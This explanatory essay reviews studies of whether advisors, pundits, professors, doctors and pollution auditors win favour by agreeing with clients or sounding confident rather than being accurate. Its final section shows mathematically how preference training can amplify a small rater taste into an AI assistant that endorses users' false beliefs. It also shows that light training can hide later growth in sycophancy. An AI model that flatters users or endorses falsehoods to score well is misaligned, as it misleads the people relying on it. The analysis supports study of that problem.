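Studies of financial advice measure how highly people rate an advisor, and these ratings would matter wherever they bring in new clients. In *Lay Evaluation of Financial Experts*, Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and colleagues (2016) asked 112 employed adults in Poland to imagine discussing life insurance with a consultant, who recommended either buying it or not buying it. Some participants then read that they liked the idea because a friend had found such a policy very profitable, while others read that they had doubts because the friend had found it very unprofitable. Everyone rated the consultant's expertise and trustworthiness from 1 to 6 at the end.

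People who favoured the insurance gave an average rating of 3.56 to a consultant who recommended it and 2.99 to one who advised against it. People who doubted it gave an average of 3.06 to the consultant who recommended it and 3.68 to the one who advised against it. These gaps of about 0.6 are larger than the effect of experience in another of the team's experiments, where a consultant with 15 years' experience scored 0.41 higher than one with a year's.

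In that experiment, and in a second one about mortgages, consultants who advised against taking a loan also received lower marks than those who suggested borrowing or waiting. In the second experiment, the penalty was largest when participants thought the client wanted the loan and disappeared when they thought the client was not keen, which suggests that they marked consultants down for opposing the client's wishes.

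These results don't show that people rated correct advice poorly, because the stories didn't reveal whether the consultant was right. The friend's experience was also evidence about the insurance, though weak, so a sensible client had some reason to doubt a consultant who contradicted it. *Tell Me What I Wanted to Hear* reports the same effect for opinions people already held, but those opinions may have rested on evidence too.

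Zaleskiewicz and Gasiorowska (2020), in *Evaluating experts may serve psychological needs*, explain the effect partly by motives that have little to do with accuracy, such as self-esteem. They also cite the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, and the ease with which people absorb advice that fits their views. Self-esteem may well matter more when people rate a consultant who has contradicted them than it did in the economics experiment, where people did no better with a stranger's answers than with their own. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since participants in the dots study followed accurate advisors more than their trust ratings implied.

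### What the laboratory leaves out

*Psychology of advisor choice*, a longer account of some of Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, explains that the tasks deliberately remove the social setting and leave only the wish for information as a reason to choose an advisor. Few people care which of two boxes has more dots, but outside the laboratory an opinion may be part of someone's identity. A voter who stops following a commentator after disagreeing about immigration may be protecting their place among like-minded friends, and may care little about how often the commentator has been right. Someone who asks whether to leave a marriage may be too upset to listen to an unwelcome answer, even a sound one.

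Identity and emotion probably make agreement more attractive, but research on how people choose their news only partly supports this. According to Jaquiery and Yeung, there is moderate evidence that people seek out sources likely to agree with them, but poor evidence that they avoid sources likely to disagree. Both kinds of evidence become less convincing as the studies become more realistic.

The experiments also didn't test long relationships. The dates experiments took about 17 minutes on average and the dots experiments about 39, and the participants had no history with their advisors. Over several years, a client might see enough outcomes to recognise an accurate advisor. But the advisor would also learn what the client likes to hear, and the client might become reluctant to leave even after the advice had proved wrong.

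## Do forecasters gain reputation by being right or by sounding sure?

Clients who can't check advice can also judge it by how sure the advisor sounds. That works well if advisors sound sure only when they have good reason to be. But if confidence attracts customers, every advisor has a reason to exaggerate. An honest forecaster who gives a share price a 70% chance of rising may lose business to one who says 95% on the same evidence. The honest forecaster is at a further disadvantage if the forecast also contradicts what the client expects.

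### Selling advice to strangers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested this by having volunteers sell advice. Advisors competed with other sellers in the first study, while in the second each had an assigned customer and no rivals. In both studies, advisors claimed more certainty than their accuracy justified, and this overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made it worse, and did so again in a third study where some advisors were better than others.

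Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts a 2009 *New Scientist* report on Moore's research, describes an experimental market for advice. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weights the advisor had chosen. The more confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and advisors gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. This trend disappeared when buyers had only one advisor and just decided whether to buy.

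A lone advisor probably only has to sound better than the customer's own guess, but one with three rivals has to sound better than the most confident of them. If one advisor narrows a weight estimate from "between 140 and 180 pounds" to "between 155 and 165", the others must narrow theirs too or lose customers, even though nobody has learned anything new about the photograph.

In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but an advisor's confidence influenced their choices more than past mistakes did. Buyers selected the more confident advisors, and advisors adapted by becoming more confident, so modest advice was harder to find by the eighth round.

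Advisors who adapt like this may not be lying. In *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, van der Weele and Schwardmann report an experiment in which people talked themselves into higher confidence when they could profit from persuading others, and that confidence made them more persuasive. A client who watches for signs of dishonesty won't catch an advisor who sincerely believes the exaggeration.

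Confidence can win over clients even when they see how the forecasts turned out. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other leaned the same way on every stock but was 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80%, for example, where the first said 65%. Both predicted 18 of 24 stocks correctly. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. In the last of three experiments, confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each advisor had made.

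Price and Stone call this a "confidence heuristic", a habit of assuming that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. But the students lost little by following it here, since both advisors predicted the same direction every time. The experiments show that the students preferred the more confident of two equally accurate advisors, but not that they would choose a confident advisor over a more accurate one.

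### When clients can see the track record

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied accuracy as well. In its first experiment, 184 participants, mostly students, again guessed weights from photographs. Each received advice from one computerised advisor, which gave a ten-pound range and the probability that the true weight fell within it. Some advisors stated about 95% confidence and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, half the advisors were always right and half always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

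At the end, participants rated their advisor's credibility. Accurate advisors averaged 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if unsure, while inaccurate ones averaged 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure. Confidence therefore raised the ratings of accurate advisors and lowered those of inaccurate ones, but accuracy mattered much more. Confidence had no clear effect on how far participants moved their own estimates towards the advice. They moved 84% of the way for accurate advisors and 54% for inaccurate ones.

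A second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could learn whether the advisor was right. Some got this feedback free, some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, and some got none. A perfect estimate earned only two tickets. The table shows how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice.

| | Free feedback | No feedback | Feedback for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
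| Confident advisor | 72% | 93% | 77% |
| Unsure advisor | 63% | 60% | 54% |

The difference in the first column could be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large for that. Without feedback, confident advisors also received higher credibility ratings (3.54 against 3.20), and accuracy made no difference because nobody could see it.

When feedback was for sale, 53% of people with an unsure advisor bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check the advisors whose claims most needed checking. People who bought no feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advice and 42% of the way towards unsure advice, while those who bought some moved 67% and 68% of the way. The buyers may have been more careful to begin with, so the feedback may not explain all of that difference. Feedback was also expensive,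 and some people may sensibly have decided it wasn't worth the price.

These advisors couldn't change their behaviour, and participants couldn't replace them. The experiments therefore measure reputation and influence, which could lead to selection, but they don't test whether clients drop advisors.

Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why feedback exposed overconfidence in their experiments but not in Price and Stone's. The most convincing is the size of the overconfidence. It is easy to catch an advisor who claims 95% confidence and is wrong five times in a row, but not one who adds 15 percentage points to a sound estimate. For the 18 stocks that both of Price and Stone's advisors called correctly, the bolder advisor's estimate was also closer to the outcome, so a student who judged the advisors one stock at a time could easily conclude that the bolder one was better.

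Clients may also forgive overconfidence they have noticed. Big Think describes a study by Kennedy, Moore and Anderson in which people kept listening to someone after learning that the person's confidence was unearned.

### Can an honest advisor admit doubt?

Well-calibrated advisors have to express doubt on hard questions, but clients don't always penalize them for it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after hearing advice, then rated the advice or chose between advisors. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but didn't mark advisors down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one result was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they tended to prefer an advisor who gave uncertain advice to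 one who gave a flat prediction.

An advisor can say "There is a 70% chance that sales will rise" with complete assurance, because the uncertainty is about sales, whereas "I'm not sure, but I think sales will rise" is a remark about the advisor. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, though, since Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added "probably".

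Price and Stone's results conflict less with Gaertig and Simmons's than they seem to. Price and Stone's students chose between two advisors who both gave probabilities, one bolder and one more cautious, while Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with certainty. People may accept that the future is uncertain and still prefer an advisor who says 80% to one who says 65%.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later studied forecasts that come with a range, such as a best guess of 5% growth and 95% confidence that it will fall between 1% and 9%. In a talk, Rude (2023) lists this work among studies suggesting that experts who give ranges may seem more credible, or at least no less so. Rude asks whether the conflict with earlier research comes from how clients perceive the uncertainty. Doubt can look like ignorance when a good judge might know the answer, such as a person's weight, but sensible when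 nobody can know it, as with next month's sales. That would help explain why confidence helped advisors in the weight-guessing markets, but it doesn't fit Price and Stone's results with stocks well.

Clients also differ in how they judge confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Reflective thinking had no such effect when the situation itself was highly certain.

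### Famous pundits and popular stock-pickers

Outside the laboratory, a forecaster's reputation builds over years and often depends on people who never check the forecasts. In *The problem with punditry*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a 20-year project that scored thousands of predictions from hundreds of political experts. On average, "boomsters" gave a 65% probability to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and "doomsters" gave 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Across all the experts, events they called 90% certain happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

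CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that Tetlock found only one consistent difference between experts, which was that the more famous ones forecast worse. Tetlock's explanation is that experts with a single big idea tell a better story. For example, a television producer might choose between a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who weighs both sides and concludes that things will probably stay as they are.

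The link between thinking style and fame was fairly weak. Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand, on the other hand" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and received less media attention (0.28), according to a passage of Tetlock's book quoted in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*. A correlation of 0.28 means that thinking style accounts for about 8% of the variation in media attention. Tetlock adds that the influence runs both ways, because overconfident experts may both attract journalists and seek them out. The first would be selection by the media, but the second could happen without it, and neither requires experts to change after becoming famous.

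Audiences, like the media, seem to prefer confident forecasters. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, collected 1.6 million predictions posted on Twitter around the 2012 baseball playoffs. They judged confidence by word choice, so a prediction that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, but a prediction that it would "beat" them did not. Among professional pundits, consistent confidence was associated with almost 17% more popularity, and perfect accuracy with only 3.5% more. Among amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%. No network had picked the amateurs, so either their followers liked confidence themselves or confident people attracted more followers for some other reason.

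These figures probably understate how much followers value accuracy. One season's playoffs are weak evidence of how good a pundit is, and most followers had presumably signed up before the games took place. Followers can notice a pundit's habit of using strong words much sooner than they can judge accuracy.

*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence about accuracy. It studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people who give unpaid stock tips on the social network StockTwits. Using a statistical model to separate skill from luck, it estimated that 28% were skilled, with tips that earned up to 2.6% a month more than the stocks' risk would predict. Another 17% had no skill. The remaining 55% were "antiskilled", and their followers would have lost 2.3% a month by the same measure. The skilled group had fewer followers than either of the other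 groups.

Skilled finfluencers also tended to go against recent price movements, the news and the mood on the platform, while antiskilled ones chased rising prices and were persistently too optimistic. Users preferred to follow less skilled finfluencers. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that users could have identified the skilled ones from their posts but mostly didn't, perhaps because people like to follow those who invest as they do.

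This looks like selection against correct disagreement, but skilled finfluencers also posted less, and posting more brings followers, so they may have had fewer followers for that reason instead. Their skill persisted over time, so it is unlikely to have been luck.

Stock analysts at brokerage firms work for employers who can check their records. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, compared analysts' earnings forecasts with their later job moves. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their peers did better. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to issue, and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. These job moves selected for optimism as well as accuracy, though an ambitious analyst who noticed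 the pattern would also have had good reason to make more optimistic forecasts.

### What happens when everyone keeps score

A forecasting tournament takes the client's opinion out of the process. Everyone gives probabilities for the same events, and a formula scores them once the results are known. The usual formula is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If *f* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

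Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both possible answers, which doubles every score.)

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. An honest forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A boastful one who says 95% scores 0.0025 or 0.9025. On average they get

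Honest: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Boastful: 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27

The boaster would have scored better by saying 50%. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². No forecaster who knows only the odds can avoid the first term. The second penalizes any gap between the forecast and the true chance, so needless caution also worsens the score. If the boomsters had always forecast exactly 65%, they would have averaged 0.38, and doomsters who always forecast exactly 70% would have averaged 0.44.

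But the honest forecaster needs time to pull ahead. On a single event, the boaster gets the better score 70% of the time. After ten independent events of this kind, the boaster leads only 15% of the time, and after a hundred, well under 1%. So an audience that remembers one spectacular call will usually remember the boaster's.

The score also doesn't depend on what other people think. If most people put the chance of an event at 30% when it is really 70%, they will average 0.37, and a forecaster who contradicts them with 70% will average 0.21. An arena voter or a paying client might mark that forecaster down for disagreeing.

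In 2011 a research agency within the US intelligence community launched much larger tournaments, in which Tetlock's group took part. The best participants became known as superforecasters. Slate Star Codex, discussing Tetlock's work on them, reports that they were less likely than others to treat things as 100% certain or to fall back on 50-50 when unsure. Thousands of forecasters answered questions over three years, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points. The gap was 20 points in the 90% predictions of Tetlock's earlier experts, though the people and questions were different.

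Scoring can help a tournament identify good forecasters and give their opinions more weight. It can also teach forecasters who see their scores to be less sure of themselves. Tetlock hopes pundits would become humbler too if the public could see their records. More recent evidence for that is indirect. In simulations based on their StockTwits data, Kakhbod and colleagues found that more transparency would make follower growth less lopsided, and that tracking quality could steer new followers towards better financial influencers.

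A badly designed contest can encourage boasting again. In a theoretical paper that LeCompte summarises, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed that forecasters have reason to state extreme probabilities when their rewards depend on beating their rivals as well as on their own accuracy. In the example above, the boaster has a 15% chance of beating the honest forecaster over ten events. If only first place is rewarded and dozens of honest forecasters give much the same answers, boasting may offer a better chance of winning.

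Scoring also requires questions with a clear answer by a known date. Smith and Wooten chose baseball because a pundit who recommends a stock can always say that it needs more time. Nobody can score vague advice either, such as a consultant's claim that a merger "could create real value".

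## What happens when professionals are chosen, rated or paid by those they judge?

Few professionals are scored on accuracy, as forecasters in a tournament are. Patients rate their doctors, students rate their professors, and in some places a factory chooses and pays the firm that reports on its pollution. These professionals can lose income or standing by being accurate, like the stock analysts whose own firms had helped to issue shares in the companies they covered.

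### Financial advisors and their fees

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people to financial advisors to pose as clients. Some presented portfolios built by "chasing returns", or buying whatever has risen most lately, which is usually a mistake but suits advisors who earn fees from what their clients buy. Others presented portfolios that ran against the advisors' interests. One kind contained company stock, and another consisted of index funds, which track a whole market at very low cost instead of paying a manager to pick shares.

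The advisors encouraged the visitors who chased returns, endorsing a mistaken belief. They also pushed for actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the shares, even when the visitor arrived with a sound portfolio that was cheap and well diversified.

Advisors who only wanted to please would have praised both portfolios, and advisors who only wanted to be right would have challenged the return-chasers and left the index investors alone. Fees explain the actual pattern better than either motive. Suppose a client has $200,000, an active fund charges 1% a year, an index fund charges 0.1%, and the advisor receives half the charge. The advisor earns $100 a year if the client stays in the index fund and $1,000 if the client switches. Even if arguing for the switch drives away half of all such clients, the advisor still makes an average of $500. (These numbers are invented.)

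The company stock case is less informative because an advisor who recommended selling might be honest or might just want the business. Someone with too much money in one company should usually sell some of it, but the sale also gives the advisor money to invest.

The study's main limitation is that it recorded what advisors recommended but not their motives, which have to be inferred. Some advisors may sincerely believe that active managers are worth the money. Others may go along with a new client's ideas at first and plan to correct those ideas after gaining the client's trust, but a visit from a pretend client would miss the later correction.

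The study also didn't follow honest advisors to see whether they lost business. In a statement to Congress, Schoar said honest advisors might struggle to compete when many customers know little about finance, because less scrupulous rivals could lure those customers with exaggerated claims. That would be selection against honest advisors, but Schoar gave it as a reason for studying the market, not as a finding.

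### Professors and their ratings

Students usually rate a course before they know how useful it will be to them. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared students' ratings with how they did in later courses, using records from 2000 to 2007 at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random in its compulsory courses. Students in introductory calculus all followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. Each professor marked one exam question for every student, so a lenient professor couldn't raise only their own students' results. The students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, whether or not they had liked calculus.

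Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised or lowered students' results in calculus and in later courses. They ranked the professors on both measures and on their average student rating for one question, which asked how effectively the professor had helped the student learn. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings put everyone in the same order, and −1 would mean that one reversed the other. The ranking by student rating had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking for calculus results and −0.31 with the ranking for later results. The professor who ranked last for later results came sixth in the ratings.

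Carrell and West give separate results for six of the questions on the rating form. Higher scores on every one went with worse later results, although for three of them the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The differences between professors were also small. A professor one standard deviation above the average raised students' later results by about 5% of a standard deviation. The effect on calculus results was about the same size, or about 0.6% of the marks in the course.

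Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Every professor saw the calculus exam in advance, so some may have taught closely to it while others spent time on a broader understanding that helped students later. Students would notice the help with the exam before they filled in their ratings, but would notice the benefit of broader understanding only afterwards, if ever. Students may also have picked up different study habits from different professors.

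The study supports the idea that people can mark down a professional who serves them well when they give the rating before the benefit arrives. It does not show that students punish contradiction in particular. The professors with low ratings may have set harder work or explained things less clearly, and nobody recorded how often they told a student that an answer was wrong. The study also covers only one subject at one unusual college, where the students are high achievers who will all become military officers.

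Students at the academy couldn't choose their professors, so a poorly rated professor lost no students. Many American colleges use ratings in decisions about promotion and tenure, which could remove effective but unpopular teachers. Carrell and West didn't follow anyone's career, but they did compare ranks at the academy. Associate and full professors did better than lecturers when judged by their students' later results and worse when judged by calculus results, so promotion had evidently not removed the more useful teachers. This is weak evidence about promotion because the lecturers are typically younger officers with master's degrees rather than academics awaiting promotion. Each professor's effect on results varied little from year to year, so there is no sign that professors were changing their teaching to suit the ratings during the study.

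### Doctors who refuse a request

A doctor who refuses a request contradicts the patient more directly than a professor who teaches an unpopular course. Jerant, Fenton and colleagues studied how patients react to such refusals, in a paper published online in November 2017 and in print in 2018. According to I.M. Matters (2017), a publication of the American College of Physicians, they collected data on 1,319 visits and measured satisfaction with six questions from a standard survey. Patients made at least one request in 68% of the visits, and doctors granted 1,441 of the 1,691 requests, or 85%.

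Patients were less satisfied after doctors refused some kinds of request. According to The Hospitalist, satisfaction dropped by about 20 percentile points when the doctor refused a referral or a new medicine, 11 for pain medication and 9 for a laboratory test. A visit that would have ranked in the middle would therefore fall to about the 30th percentile after a refused referral.

That is a large drop for one refusal, but it affects a doctor's average less. A doctor who refused such a request in one visit in ten would lose about two points overall. Whether that loss is worth avoiding depends on how the doctor's employer uses the scores.

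The researchers adjusted for patients' health, personality and worry about their health, among other things, but they didn't randomly assign refusals. Doctors who refuse more may also listen less or explain themselves badly, and patients may be reacting to that. Dissatisfaction can also come before a refusal. The Rheumatologist notes that patients sometimes ask for a specialist because they are already unhappy with their care. If doctors refuse those patients more often, refusals will be associated with low satisfaction even if they don't cause it. The study also included only 250 refusals, an average of 36 for each of the seven kinds of request.

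As 2 Minute Medicine points out, the study had no data on whether patients were requesting care of little value, which is its largest gap for the question of correct disagreement. Refusing a scan will annoy a patient whether the scan is useless or necessary, but the doctor is right to refuse only if it is useless. The study therefore can't show that patients punish good judgement more than bad.

The study also can't show whether doctors give in. They may have granted 85% of requests because most were sensible. Joseph Ross, who wrote an editorial on the study, told The Rheumatologist that doctors are often wary of refusing, partly because it affects satisfaction and partly because explaining a refusal takes longer than processing the order. Only the first reason would be an adaptation to ratings. Refusing would still take longer without them, so doctors at a hospital that scrapped its satisfaction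 survey might grant nearly as many requests as before.

### Auditors whom the polluter hires

A trial, unlike observational data, can settle whether professionals distort the truth because of how clients choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran one with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

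Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system that the trial covered, each factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the regulator. The formal safeguards include a rule that an audit firm can't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and another that lets the regulator strike off auditors who file false reports.

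A plant could shop around for a favourable report, and an auditor could win business by becoming known as lenient. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator assumed this and gave most reports only a token review.

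The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and ran for two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the ordinary system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
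- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, and it didn't affect their pay.

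The repeat readings showed that the ordinary reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for fine particles in chimney gases, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows how many particle readings fell in that range.

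| | Ordinary system | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The changed rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the gap in the right-hand column of the table shows.

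About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with the changed rules. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the power or water in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

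The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. It comes partly from a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

### Did honest auditors replace dishonest ones?

Many of the audit firms that gave polluters clean reports were able to report the truth, and did so when it no longer lost them business. In the second year, 15 of the 34 active firms worked under both the old and the changed rules at once, as nine had in the first year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant with the changed rules. The difference across all firms was slightly smaller,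 at 15 points, which suggests that the changed rules did not work mainly by bringing in better auditors.

This is adaptation, and it reverses quickly when the incentives change. But a firm can employ several audit teams, so it might have sent its more careful people to the plants where engineers could check their work. The comparison within firms is also less precise when it uses only the readings that engineers repeated, where the effect is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

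A random draw decided which plants got the changed rules, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the results. That makes the trial much stronger evidence than the other three cases that the terms on which professionals work affect their honesty. It can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, because every treated plant got all four changes. Testing every combination of the changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few plants per group to measure anything well.

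Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor who passed a surprise check would still lose clients to a more lenient firm. With random assignment but no re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor for a good report, and the auditor could keep a higher fee without doing the extra work. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would still have to cut corners.

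Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, just when accuracy pay began, so the bonus probably helped. But it began at all the treated plants at once, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that firms began to report more accurately at ordinary plants soon after engineers re-checked their work, perhaps because they feared checks there too. Higher income alone is unlikely to explain the more accurate reports at treated plants, because a firm that worked under both sets of rules had the extra money in both places.

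Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent to pollute less, and produced benefits of about $7,300. But the test lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might start to collude with the engineers who check them.

A polluting factory differs from most clients in this research because its manager may know that the plant is over the limit and want to hide this from the regulator. The student in the economics experiment didn't know which advisor was right. The lenient auditor is selling a false statement for someone else to read, rather than flattering a mistaken client. The trial is therefore good evidence of what auditors will do for money, but it doesn't test whether people enjoy agreement.

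Some honest auditors survived even in the ordinary market. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the same team found that quality was low overall but that some auditors performed well. The better auditors appeared to earn more from both audits and consulting, although the estimates are imprecise. Plants that hired them also received fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these auditors survived because their reputation protected selected clients from the regulator's scrutiny. If so, accuracy was worth paying for in this market because the regulator valued it.

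## How can preference training amplify a small taste for agreement?

Preference training changes an AI model's answers much as new pay terms changed the Gujarat auditors' reports, with a reward model's score in place of pay. Suppose raters slightly prefer answers that endorse a false belief, choosing them over corrections 60% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that the trained assistant can endorse the belief far more or far less often than that, because the rate also depends on what the assistant said before training and on how strongly training pushes it towards high scores.

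### How training reweights answers

Preference training starts with a base model, which here means the assistant as it stood just before this step. If many people ask it the same question, it gives some answers often and others rarely. An assistant that pursued high scores alone could end up exploiting flaws in the reward model, so developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of this optimisation, so a higher β means a smaller penalty. (Many other papers use β for the size of the penalty, so their high values correspond to low ones here.)

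If the optimisation works perfectly, it changes the chance of each answer as follows:

new chance = old chance × e^(β × reward) / *Z*

Here e^(β × reward) is the answer's weight, and *Z* is the average weight of the base model's answers. Dividing by *Z* makes the new chances add up to 1.

Suppose the base model endorses a false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If raters prefer endorsements to corrections 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores endorsements higher by ln 1.5, or 0.405. At β = 1, each endorsement then has 1.5 times the weight of a correction. Out of 100 answers, the 80 corrections count as 80 and the 20 endorsements count as 30, so the endorsement rate rises to 30/110, or 27%. At β = 5, each endorsement has 1.5⁵, or 7.6, times the weight of a correction. The table shows how often the trained model endorses the belief.

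| Raters' preference (endorsement : correction) | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 51:49 | 20% | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| 40:60 | 20% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |

Training amplifies a taste for correction as readily as a taste for agreement. A weaker taste needs stronger optimisation, but even the 51:49 preference would produce 93% endorsement at β = 100. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, without a penalty for departing from the base model, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give the majority's preferred answer every time. The model matches the raters' split only when β is 1 and the base model gives both answers equally often.

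These values of β are plausible, since Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models at settings equivalent to 1, 2 and 10. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so we can't infer a company's β from the table.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule that covers answers with any mixture of scores:

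change in endorsement rate = Cov(endorsement, e^(β × reward)) / *Z*

The covariance is positive when endorsing answers tend to have above-average weights under the base model. Agreement with false beliefs rises exactly when that is so. If *p* is the base model's endorsement rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of endorsing and correcting answers, the rule becomes

change in endorsement rate = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

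In the 60:40 example at β = 5, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.59 / 2.32, a rise of 45 percentage points.

If the base model never endorses the belief, *p* is zero and stays zero however much the reward favours agreement, because this kind of training can only multiply the chance of an answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost vanishes when the base model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user thinks. But even a small chance can grow. A base model that endorsed the belief once in a thousand answers would do so 0.8% of the time at β = 5 and about 5% at β = 10.

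When β is small, the weight e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change in endorsement is roughly

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean reward of endorsements − mean reward of corrections)

Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and falls if they score lower. At β = 0.1, the 60:40 preference would add only about two-thirds of a percentage point to the original 20%.

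Average scores are a poor guide to the effect of strong optimisation, because a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of endorsements score 0 and the remaining 5%, perhaps the most charmingly written, score 3. Corrections score much higher on average, so light training (β = 1) reduces endorsement from 20% to 15%. Endorsement then rises to 42% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3, as the model learns to give the charming endorsements. A developer who tested the model after light training would see sycophancy falling and might expect more training to reduce it further. Shapira and colleagues prove that the opposite can also happen, when a few very high-scoring corrections reverse an early rise in agreement.

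### From raters' choices to rewards

The example assumed that every endorsement beats every correction 60:40, but with real answers the odds vary from pair to pair. Shapira and colleagues consider every "mixed pair" of one endorsing answer and one correcting answer. They take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the endorsement in each pair, then average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and developers have unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward between endorsements and corrections. Pairs of two endorsements or two corrections can't create the gap, because they don't compare one kind of answer with the other.

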